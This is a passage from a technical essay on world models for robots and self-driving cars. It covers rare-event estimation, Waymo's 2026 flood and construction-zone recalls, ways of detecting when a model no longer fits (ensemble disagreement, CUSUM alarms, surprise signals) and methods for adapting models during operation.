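The second model's one-metre error would count against an accurate reference if it made an unsafe gap look safe, while a one-centimetre error usually would not. The result also depends on the planner, since one that left 1.5 metres of clearance would avoid the cones with either model. Wang and colleagues therefore want testers to report the planner, the planning horizon and the actual outcome alongside the score. The harder problem is finding a reference for a situation nobody has recorded.

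Developers can also change the training objective. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to the path of a good controller, which improved learning on the cart-pole task. But the transitions that matter for safety may be far from that path, such as when a car has already begun to slide. Developers could give those transitions more weight instead, but only if the corpus contains some of them and someone has identified them.

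### When the corpus goes out of date

Good–Turing treats the next observation as a draw from the same process as the earlier ones. If the process changes, the estimate can be far too low. Let u be the share of unseen kinds under the old process, δ the share of encounters that now come from a new one, and v the share of those that are of unseen kinds. The probability of meeting something new becomes

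(1 − δ)u + δv

For the fleet with the 3% estimate, suppose that 5% of unusual encounters next year involve a new type of delivery robot, and that 80% of those encounters are of kinds not seen in the corpus. The overall share of unseen kinds would then be 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 6.9%, more than twice the estimate. Analyzing the old recordings could not have revealed this increase, because they contain no information about δ.

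Later recordings can reveal that the environment has changed. Engineers can use one year's data to estimate the share of encounters that will be of a new kind, then measure that share in the first few hundred encounters of the next year. If the estimate was 3% and the measured share is 7%, chance is an unlikely explanation, provided that the labels were the same in both years and the fleet drove in the same places. A change can also make a corpus wrong without producing a new kind of event. If the city reverses a one-way street, every sign and vehicle on it is familiar, but the model may predict traffic from the wrong direction.

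### Generalisation, targeted data and human drivers

The main objection to the argument is that a model can predict an event correctly without having seen it. A model trained on cyclists in sunshine and cars in snow may predict a cyclist in snow quite well. Twenty conditions can combine in more than a million ways, but if they interact only in pairs, a model has to learn just 20 individual effects and 190 pairwise ones. Large models can also learn from far more than a fleet's own recordings. According to Baraldi and colleagues, developers trained Cosmos, a family of general-purpose video world models, on about 100 million clips. Public video includes many cars driving into floods, which partly makes up for the shortage of such events in recordings from robotaxi companies, whose drivers are cautious.

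This objection shows that a model need not fail on everything outside its corpus. It applies less well when a combination changes the meaning of its parts, as when a road worker holds a stop sign. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese commentary on world models and road works, argues that scenes covered in training can cause new failures when combined with particular speeds, traffic flows and temporary signs. Internet video also rarely includes steering and brake commands, so it contains more information about what happens than about what an action causes. Generalisation reduces the number of examples developers need, but they still have to find out where it stops working.

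Another approach is to collect more data where the model is least accurate. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2024) describes a method for doing this called WAKER. An agent explores many simulated environments, which differ in features such as terrain or the arrangement of objects. WAKER estimates the world model's error in each environment from ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several models trained on the same data. It then sends the agent more often to environments with high estimated error. Policies trained in the resulting world models performed better in difficult environments than policies trained in world models built from randomly sampled environments. The method also addresses objective mismatch to some extent, because it aims to reduce the largest error across environments, whereas ordinary training reduces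 the average.

WAKER can find gaps only within a set of environments that someone has already built. Ensemble disagreement can also be low where all the models make the same mistake. Developers can't produce a flood on public roads when they need data on one, though simulators can supply synthetic floods. New data may also have side effects. 具身研习社 describes research at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which training improves an autonomous vehicle's safety in some scenarios and reduces it in others. Targeted collection still works well for many gaps, but it adds data wherever the model is weak, so the corpus is no longer fixed.

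Human drivers also lack experience of most rare events. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, so Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to more than 400 driving lifetimes. Most people have never met an elephant on the road, but they know enough about large animals to brake for one. They also make serious mistakes. The US National Weather Service attributes more than half of flood drownings to people driving into dangerous water. Gaps in a vehicle's training corpus therefore don't imply that it is more dangerous than a human driver, and Waymo's crash record is much better than its human benchmark. However, the cars in a fleet share the same software, so they may all misread a row of cones that only some human drivers would misread.

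### Waymo's recalls for floods and road works

Waymo's 2026 recalls are a good test of the argument because they concern familiar hazards. Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes an empty robotaxi that came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio on 20 April. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads.

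In this case, the car recognised the hazard but responded badly, and Waymo has not explained why. If a world model was involved, it may have underestimated the effect of the water, as could happen if its training corpus contained mostly shallow puddles and cautious drivers. Alternatively, the prediction may have been adequate but the planner ranked the risks badly. The restriction to higher-speed roads makes the second explanation plausible, because a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind.

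As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes on the day of the incident to narrow its cars' operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to operate. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company that it still had to supply a final remedy. On 20 May, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding began before forecasters had issued a flash-flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its weather inputs. A limit based on weather can fail when the forecast is late, and it may not protect against flooding from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about burst water mains.

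A robotaxi in Atlanta may have had a different fault. Its rider, Knudsen, said it got stuck in a flooded church car park and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, Knudsen said, it drove into a flooded road "at normal speed". If Knudsen judged the speed correctly, the car may not have recognised the second flood, whereas the San Antonio car recognised the water and slowed down.

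The other main recall that spring and summer, 26E035, covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 such entries and mentions other events without details. More followed in November.

| Date and place (2026) | What happened | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and response to them |
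| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
| 5 November, US Route 101 | Three cars entered an active construction closure | Restricted freeway driving in other markets and filed a new recall |

Waymo reported that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. It reported that its cars in the Bay Area had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone, which leaves the cause uncertain. A car that doesn't recognise a closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it but swerves in to avoid a slow lorry needs to rank risks differently. 具身研习社 draws the same distinction and notes that the two faults can look identical from outside the car.

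Waymo's remedy addresses both causes, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. The slowdown and remote help are useful even if recognition remains imperfect, since neither requires the car to be certain that it is in a construction zone.

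Engineers with access to the logs could separate the causes by replaying each drive into a construction zone in simulation, with the zone marked by hand. If the car then stays out, recognition was at fault; otherwise, the fault lies in prediction, ranking or control. They could then also correct the prediction by hand and see whether the planner chooses correctly. To find out whether missing data caused the fault, they would have to count similar closures in the corpus, add examples, retrain the model and test it on closures from another city. Waymo has not published such results, and the filings don't establish what part, if any, a learned world model played. Wang and colleagues warn against blaming the predictive model for every collision, since a badly specified cost function or a fault in carrying out the command can also cause one.

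Public evidence supports some premises better than others. A lack of floods or road works in the corpus is a poor explanation for the failures, though a particular layout of cones may still have been new. The absence of bad outcomes from the corpus could explain why the San Antonio car drove on, but so could a badly chosen planning objective. The Phoenix entries more closely fit the premise that the environment changes after the data is recorded. A ramp that is open in the recordings and on the map can be closed later, and part of Waymo's remedy was to give the fleet more current information about closures.

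The three cars entered the closure on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), more than four months after the software update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo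 filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, the same number as in June, and notes that the remedy for closed lanes was still in development.

The problem continued after 13 known failures, a targeted update and a fleet-wide release, although the changes may have reduced it. Nobody outside the company can calculate the change in the failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after June. Similarly, Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and federal investigators are examining another such incident from January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). A stopped school bus is among the most familiar road hazards, so familiarity alone doesn't reliably predict whether a car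 will behave correctly.

### When thousands of traffic lights fail at once

In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's robotaxis had a suitable rule for each junction, but some stopped at dark traffic lights and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

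Doubling the number of requests from cars can much more than double the wait. Suppose 20 staff each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait only seconds. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Stuck cars also block junctions, which can create more difficult situations and more requests.

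Recordings of single cars at dark signals would not have revealed this problem, however many the corpus contained, because the new factor was the number of cars requesting help at the same time. That number depended on the size of the outage, the fleet and the support team. The outage also illustrates a weakness of Good–Turing. The 7,000 crossings provide much less evidence about dark signals than 7,000 independent crossings would, because they largely came from one power failure on one day.

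Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional power outages, so that a car at a dark signal can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the load on staff in the next large outage, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff had been telling cars to wait, which Waymo has not disclosed.

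## Detecting that a world model no longer fits

A fixed training corpus leaves gaps, so a deployed robot needs to detect when its world model's predictions have become unreliable. Three signals can help: prediction error, ensemble disagreement, and the distance between the robot's current situation and the nearest ones in the corpus.

A car approaching a bend can compute the disagreement between its models and the distance from the corpus before it brakes, but it can compute the prediction error only afterwards. Prediction error is the only one of the three that uses the outcome. Suppose the brakes have weakened overnight and everything else looks the same as yesterday. The models receive the same inputs, so their predictions, their disagreement and the distance from the corpus are all unchanged. The first evidence comes when the car brakes and slows less than predicted. After that, models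 that take recent history as input may also start to disagree, because the history now includes unusually weak braking.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) kept Dreamer's world model running after training and used it as a monitor. At every step the model predicted the next 16 steps, and once those steps had passed, they averaged the differences between the predicted and measured values. The error rose when they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure and when they hit a real 600-gram drone with a broomstick.

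Their simulated robot arm shows why setting an alarm threshold can be hard. The average error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm found and lifted a ball, as it had learned to do, and fell to about 0.4 once the arm held the ball in place. The researchers then altered the elbow joint so that the same command turned it further, and the error rose to about 1.0. A threshold low enough to catch this defect would also have caused a false alarm during the normal lift. The elbow's rotation speed showed the fault much more clearly than the average.

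How far ahead a monitor checks predictions also affects what it can detect. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that changes the rules of simple simulated worlds, a Dreamer-style model's one-step error rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 under unfamiliar rules, but its rollout error was about four times as large by the sixteenth step. A monitor that checks only the next step could therefore miss a change that ruins a longer plan, but checking a 16-step prediction requires waiting for all 16 steps to happen.

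### Lack of knowledge and real randomness

A large prediction error can also be due to chance. If a pedestrian is equally likely to walk round a puddle on the left or the right, a model that always predicts left will be wrong half the time, even though nothing has changed. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) notes that comparing the outcome with a single prediction may penalise such normal variation.

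Researchers call uncertainty from real randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Someone who knows that a die is fair still can't predict the next roll, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that more training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, although measuring additional variables can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a model can't distinguish slippery tables from others, the distance a mug slides will look random no matter how many slides are in the training data, but a friction sensor would make that distance predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for too many different ideas.

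An ensemble is meant to measure lack of knowledge. Engineers train M models, usually on the same data but with different random starting parameters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines their mean prediction μ and disagreement u for a state s and action a as

μ(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ f̂ₘ(s, a)

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖f̂ₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Suppose five models predict that a mug will slide 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 centimetres on a familiar table. The mean is 5 and the disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.4. On an unfamiliar surface they predict 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10, so the mean is 6 and the disagreement is 9.2. The robot can respond to the higher disagreement by moving the mug more cautiously.

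### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Write each model's prediction as the true value f, plus an error b that all the models share, plus an error eₘ of its own. Subtracting the mean prediction gives

f̂ₘ − μ = (f + b + eₘ) − (f + b + ē) = eₘ − ē

where ē is the average of the individual errors. The shared error b cancels out, so it has no effect on the disagreement, however large it is. If five models trained on dry roads predict stopping distances of 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 metres on a road covered with invisible ice, their disagreement is as low as on the familiar table. The car may need 90 metres.

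Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such shared errors are to be expected. The members of a typical ensemble learn from one dataset and differ only in chance features of training such as starting parameters, so their disagreement doesn't show how their predictions would change with a different dataset. The researchers tested a ten-model ensemble on a small artificial problem with a known answer. In a region where the data had almost no noise but the pattern was hard to learn, the models were consistently wrong but disagreed little, and their estimates of noise in the data included their own error. Training each member on a different resample of the data still left the uncertainty estimates too low. The researchers recommend treating these estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. Although high disagreement is a good reason for caution, its absence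 is only weak evidence that the predictions are right, especially since a planner may search out actions that all the models wrongly favour.

### Disagreement that fades along a rollout

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another problem when a model predicts many steps ahead. They trained two versions of Dreamer's latent model on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs of a million steps for each task, and measured disagreement among five additional predictors. For each trained model, they chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

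The error in body position grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In those from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same level. The model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent state drifts towards regions with plenty of training data, which they call attractors. For example, a rollout might begin with a car in a skid, where the models disagree. A few predicted steps later, the latent state may resemble ordinary driving, so the models agree again and the predicted car is back in its lane while the real one would be heading for the barrier. In a similar running task, the predictions of an ensemble that modelled body positions directly, without a latent state,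 became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. The evidence for attractors comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers describe the effect as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The mismatch between error and disagreement is better established, though only for Dreamer-type models in simulation.

A planner could record the highest disagreement anywhere along a rollout, which would catch the skid but wouldn't help with rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement never rose. Fresh observations are a better remedy. The model's errors from unfamiliar states started large but shrank when it received a real observation at every step. However, neither a planner nor a policy that learns from imagined rollouts has observations from the future.

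### Distance from the data and other predictors of error

A program can measure how far the current camera image is from the training corpus by encoding the image as a vector and finding the most similar vector in the corpus. This can reveal unfamiliar situations even when the models agree, but unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. For example, a purple mug may be far from anything in the corpus and still slide exactly like a white one. The method can also miss dangers that the camera doesn't show, such as ice that looks like a familiar wet road.

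Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, provide evidence that errors do concentrate where data are sparse. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and identified three kinds of error:

- The encoder and decoder may misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, they sometimes put the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from training.
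- The predictor may ignore the action. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the actions among examples and checked whether the prediction error rose.
- A rollout may depart from what is physically possible, such as when a ball that has left play in the game Pong jumps back in.

They then tested three warning signals that require neither the true outcome nor extra training. One converts a predicted latent state into an image and back again, and measures how much the state has changed:

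uᵣ = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The model makes each prediction by refining random noise in several passes. Another signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later passes, and the third measures how much predictions differ when the model starts from different noise. Fast movement in a scene raises all three signals even when the predictions are good, so Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the typical amount of movement in the scene. Across 9,000 sequences left out of training, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had an absolute value of about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

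They also adjusted how often training sampled each task so that tasks with short recordings counted as much as those with long ones. All three warning signals fell and the rollouts became more accurate, which supports the claim that missing data caused many of the errors. But all the experiments were in simulation, without real sensor noise, and the 0.80 correlation was measured in environments whose rules stayed the same. If a car's brakes weakened overnight, none of these signals would change before the car first braked.

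### Detecting dropped cables

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares several signals for detecting failures on a real two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, and the main failure was dropping a cable. The researchers trained a small world model only on successful runs. The model predicted a range of possible next states, and they used the width of that range as its uncertainty.

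| Signal | Successful runs correctly passed | Failed runs correctly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Distance from known good states | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |

Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did better because a prediction can match the outcome by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. But the evidence for a difference between the top two signals is weak. The test set had only seven successful runs and nine failures, so one failed run accounts for 11 percentage points, more than the 7.6-point gap between the signals. Distance did much worse, but it used a different encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal.

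In one failed run, uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable, which suggests that rising uncertainty could sometimes give an early warning. It also rose during aborted grasps that were not failures. In a simulated test, uncertainty rose when the researchers reduced a block's friction, but also when they changed only its colour. Ward and colleagues warn that a threshold based on earlier successful runs may become inaccurate as hardware wears or sensors drift.

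### When to raise the alarm

A monitor that reacts to every large error will raise many false alarms, so it helps to add up evidence over time. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, does this in three steps:

1. Convert the latest error into a score z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its normal average.
2. Update a running sum, which starts at zero: S = max(0, S + z − k).
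3. Raise the alarm if S exceeds a threshold h.

The constant k, called the slack, stops small fluctuations from building up. If k = 0.5, h = 8 and the error jumps so that z stays at 2.5, each reading adds 2 to the sum, which rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The alarm fires on the fifth reading, because after the fourth the sum only equals the threshold h. A single reading of z = 6 raises the sum from 0 to 5.5, and eleven normal readings of z = 0 then bring it back to 0 without an alarm.

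A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table keeps k at 0.5 and uses a standard approximation, which assumes normal readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Threshold h | Reading on which the alarm fires if z stays at 2.5 | Average time between false alarms, at ten readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3rd | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 5th | 32 minutes |
| 16 | 9th | 66 days |

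Doubling the threshold from 8 to 16 delays detection by four readings, or 0.4 seconds, and makes false alarms about 3,000 times rarer. But the added delay is longer for subtler changes. If z stays at 1, detection takes 17 readings with a threshold of 8 and 33 with a threshold of 16. Real errors tend to come in runs because consecutive camera frames are similar, so false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows.

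In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) found this trade-off between speed and false positives when they compared their detector with one that applies CUSUM to an ensemble's errors. In a pole-balancing task with a small disturbance, the CUSUM detector reacted in about 6 steps and theirs in about 52. But the CUSUM detector's false-positive rate on that task reached 68%, compared with 1% or less for theirs.

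The test also depends on the baseline for normal error. A model's errors change while it is still learning, even if the world doesn't, so *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) compares each error with a moving average of recent ones. This method detected abrupt changes within 200 to 1,000 frames. But a moving baseline also adapts to slow changes, so the test can miss them. Suppose an arm's gripper pads wear a little on every pass, so that the error grows by 0.001 standard deviations each time, and the baseline is the average of the last 100 passes. That average lags about 50 passes behind, so z averages only about 0.05, far below the slack of 0.5. After 5,000 passes, the error is five standard deviations above its original level, but the test still treats it as almost normal. Engineers can guard against this by keeping a second, fixed baseline from when they last checked the arm.

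### One error with four explanations

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its controller commands braking of 4 metres per second squared. The world model predicts a speed of 8 metres per second after half a second, but the reading is 9. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reading after 0.5 s (predicted: 8) | Reading after 1 s (predicted: 6) | What would help to confirm it |
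|---|---|---|---|
| The road is slippery and halves the braking | 9 | 8 | The wheels turn more slowly than the car's speed implies |
| The speed sensor reads 1 m/s too high | 9 | 7 | The error remains at a steady speed, and a second sensor disagrees |
| The reading arrives 0.25 s late | 9 | 7 | The error disappears at a steady speed, and the time stamps are old |
| The brakes apply half the commanded force | 9 | 8 | The measured brake pressure is too low |

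The first reading can't separate these explanations. The second narrows them to two pairs, but telling the explanations within a pair apart requires other information. The difference matters because a car on a slippery road should leave a longer gap, while a car with a bad speed sensor should stop relying on that sensor.

Domberg and Schildbach encountered several of these causes when they moved their controller from a simulated drone to a real one. They used prediction errors to find late sensor readings and mismatched control outputs, but had to interpret the errors themselves. They observed that a change affecting the whole robot, such as stronger gravity, tends to cause small errors in many measurements, while a local fault causes larger errors in a few. *MEND* (2026) similarly reports that errors in predicted images become more concentrated in particular regions as they grow, which could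 show engineers where to look.

Some faults can be detected without a world model. According to the surgical-robot study, a simple dedicated check may be enough to detect a frozen camera. Independent checks are also useful because, as Wang and colleagues warn, components that share data and representations can fail together. If the monitor uses the same faulty encoder as the planner, it may miss the error that misleads the planner.

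### Blaming the world or the sensor

The same signal can support opposite responses. Many latent world models compute a measure of surprise,

KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

where hₜ summarises the history and xₜ is the new sensor input. The term p is the model's forecast of the latent state before it receives the input, and q is its estimate afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. If the input is what the model expected, surprise is low.

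Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues treat high surprise as evidence of a lasting change in the environment or in how it appears, which they call a novelty. Their detector compares surprise with a limit that it computes from the model's other outputs, so nobody has to tune a threshold. When it detects a novelty, an operator can stop the agent or retrain it. But surprise can be high merely because the agent never explored a situation. One agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had rarely seen the door from the right. When it started on that side, the detector flagged the view as a novelty, although the door had not changed. The detector's accuracy in this environment was 0.49, and rose to 0.91 when the researchers trained the agent from both sides.

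Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, instead treat high surprise as a sign that a sensor has failed. When surprise is abnormally high, their system searches for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. It trains with sensors randomly missing so that it can work without them. In a driving simulator, the system kept earning high rewards as up to five sensors failed, from faults including glare, blocked views and delayed images.

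An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another. Instead, the system rejects an image if its reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal and attempts to clean it up have failed. The agent then acts on the world model's predictions until it receives an acceptable image. This can work for a short burst of glare, but the predictions gradually drift from reality.

The system could discard a correct observation because it contradicts the model. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and only the front camera has a clear view. The camera's image is surprising, while the other sensors' readings match the model's prediction of an empty road. Choosing the least surprising combination of sensors could then exclude the only one that has detected the pedestrian. The multi-sensor experiments didn't test this case, because they injected artificial faults and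 always left at least one sensor unaffected. A car could reduce the risk by slowing down whenever it rejects a sensor, and by checking whether the rejected images are consistent with each other, since a real pedestrian, unlike random noise, moves smoothly from frame to frame.

Robots can also run deliberate tests. For example, an arm that has started to misplace mugs can move its empty gripper along a familiar path. If the joint readings match the predictions, the arm itself is probably working, and the mug or the table is a more likely cause. Finding the cause before retraining the model matters because a model trained on readings from a car's faulty speed sensor would wrongly predict weak braking.

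## Updating a world model while the robot operates

If a robot's world model no longer matches its environment and its sensors are working, the robot can use its latest actions and their outcomes to correct the model. It can update a short description of current conditions that the model takes as input, train small modules added around the model, or change the model's own weights, the numbers learned in training. Changing more of the model can correct more kinds of error, but a bad update can also do more damage.

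### Inferring current conditions

Context inference leaves all the weights as they were. The model takes an extra input e, a code for conditions that no single observation reveals, and the robot infers e from recent transitions:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ, e)

Suppose a car's model has learned from many road surfaces how grip, represented by e, affects braking. On a dry road the car can decelerate at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Later, the wheels slip while the car brakes from 10 metres per second, and it decelerates at only 2 metres per second squared. Once the car infers the new e, its predicted stopping distance from 20 metres per second rises to 100 metres, although it has never braked from that speed on this road.

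*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to keep a four-legged robot walking on unfamiliar ground. The walking policy first trained in simulation, where 17 values describing the conditions are known, such as the friction, the load and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these values into eight numbers, and the policy learned to adapt its walking to them. The 17 values are unknown on a real robot, so a second network learned to infer the eight numbers from the last half-second of joint movements and commands. This is possible because a leg that slips or carries a load doesn't move exactly as commanded. The second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy chooses actions 100 times a second.

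In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 52.1% without the second network and 76.2% when it received the true values of the eight numbers. A version that estimated the 17 physical values directly succeeded in 56.5%. One reason may be that different conditions can have the same effect on the legs. The robot can't always distinguish a heavy load from weak motors, but it may not need to if both require the same gait.

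A real 12-kilogram robot with plastic wrapped round its feet then crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the robot had recovered its rhythm. But the robot had no camera to detect slippery ground ahead, so it had to slip before it could adapt. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the approach by training the policy further with the imperfect inferred numbers, so that it learned to allow for their errors. *LocoFormer* (2025) extended it by using a much longer history to let a single policy control many legged and wheeled robots.

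RMA adapts how a robot walks but doesn't predict the result of a step. LeMémoire, the memory system from Pinon and colleagues, applies context inference to a world model and computes a new code before every plan. On PushT, memory raised success by 18 percentage points under kinds of change absent from training, so a code can sometimes help beyond the conditions it was trained on. A robot can still be far from reliable despite such gains. On Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, success outside the training range was 28.9% with memory and 11.9% for the base model.

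Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, gave a frozen world model up to 256 observed transitions from a new environment and tested it on combinations of rules that had appeared only separately in training, such as rotated commands together with bouncing off walls. The accuracy gained from 256 transitions grew with the amount of training, by 34.5 percentage points between the smallest and largest training runs in one simulated world and by 75.7 in the other. But in the first world, the largest models navigated worse than some smaller ones even though their training loss was lower. The robot also collected its 256 transitions by acting at random, which is harmless in a grid world but would be dangerous in a car on ice.

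### Latent trend embedding

A robot can also find the code for hidden conditions by trial and error. *Few-Shot Adaptation to Non-Stationary Environments via Latent Trend Embedding for Robotics* (Fujii, Kameda and colleagues, 2026) studies factory robots that pick up portions of chopped green onions or sliced chili peppers. The weight of a portion depends partly on moisture and density, which the robot's depth camera can't detect, so two trays that look the same can yield different weights. The paper calls its code for these conditions a Trend ID.

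The model predicts a probability distribution for the weight y from a depth image x, the depth a to which the gripper reaches into the food, and the Trend ID e. In a new environment, the robot makes 5 to 10 grasps and weighs each one. It then searches for the Trend ID that makes the measured weights most probable:

e* = argminₑ Σⱼ −log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, aⱼ, e)

The search uses gradients, like ordinary training, but adjusts only e. For example, if portions have been heavier than expected, the search can move e towards values that the model associates with dense or wet food.

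During training, each example has its own Trend ID, so the model could ignore the image and store the correct weight in the Trend ID. Training errors would then be tiny, but the model would learn nothing about food. Fujii and colleagues discourage this by penalising abrupt changes in the Trend ID over time, since moisture and density usually change slowly between grasps.

The researchers collected 900 grasps from three factories in 20 sessions and kept two sessions for testing. The Trend IDs fitted to the test sessions fell within the region that the training sessions occupied. This shows that the search found plausible codes, but the researchers don't report how much the codes improved weight predictions or grasping. A code within that region might also be the wrong one.

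Context inference doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase what the model learned in training. If a wet table dries, the context code e can return to its earlier value. But the model must have learned in training how to use the code. If no training environment had crossed wires that swapped left and right, there may be no value of e that makes the model predict their effect.

### Training small modules around a frozen model

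The next option is to add trainable corrections before and after the original predictor. In Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), *Sandwich-Residuals*, the encoder and predictor stay frozen. Let u be the encoded command, q the encoded state of the robot's own body and ẑ the model's prediction. The main corrections are

ũ = u + r₁(u, q)

z̃ = ẑ + r₂(ẑ)

and a further module corrects the encoded camera image. Each r starts at or very near zero, so the system initially behaves like the original model. After every short block of actions, it compares its prediction with the outcome and takes one training step on the corrections. It discards them at the end of the episode, meaning one attempt at the task.

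Suppose a new motor moves a gripper 10 centimetres when the controller commands 5. The correction r₁ can learn to turn the code for a 5-centimetre command into the code for a 10-centimetre one. The frozen predictor already models what a 10-centimetre movement does to a mug, so it doesn't need retraining.

The added modules have about 99,500 parameters. In a version of PushT with blurred images and a controller that responded twice as strongly, they raised the success rate from 40.4% to 87.6%. Without the command correction, which has 210 parameters, the success rate was 77.6%. In a maze with blurred images and strong damping, which slows moving objects faster, the corrections to the prediction mattered most. Removing them reduced the success rate from 65.6% to 56.4%, while removing all the input corrections reduced it only to 64.4%.

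Small modules don't proportionally reduce the computation needed for an update, because computing the gradient for the input corrections still requires working backwards through the whole predictor. They also can't recover information that the frozen encoder has discarded. On a simulated robot arm that moves a cube, average success was 60.0% with the modules and 58.7% without them, a difference smaller than its standard error.

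### AdaJEPA changes the model's own weights

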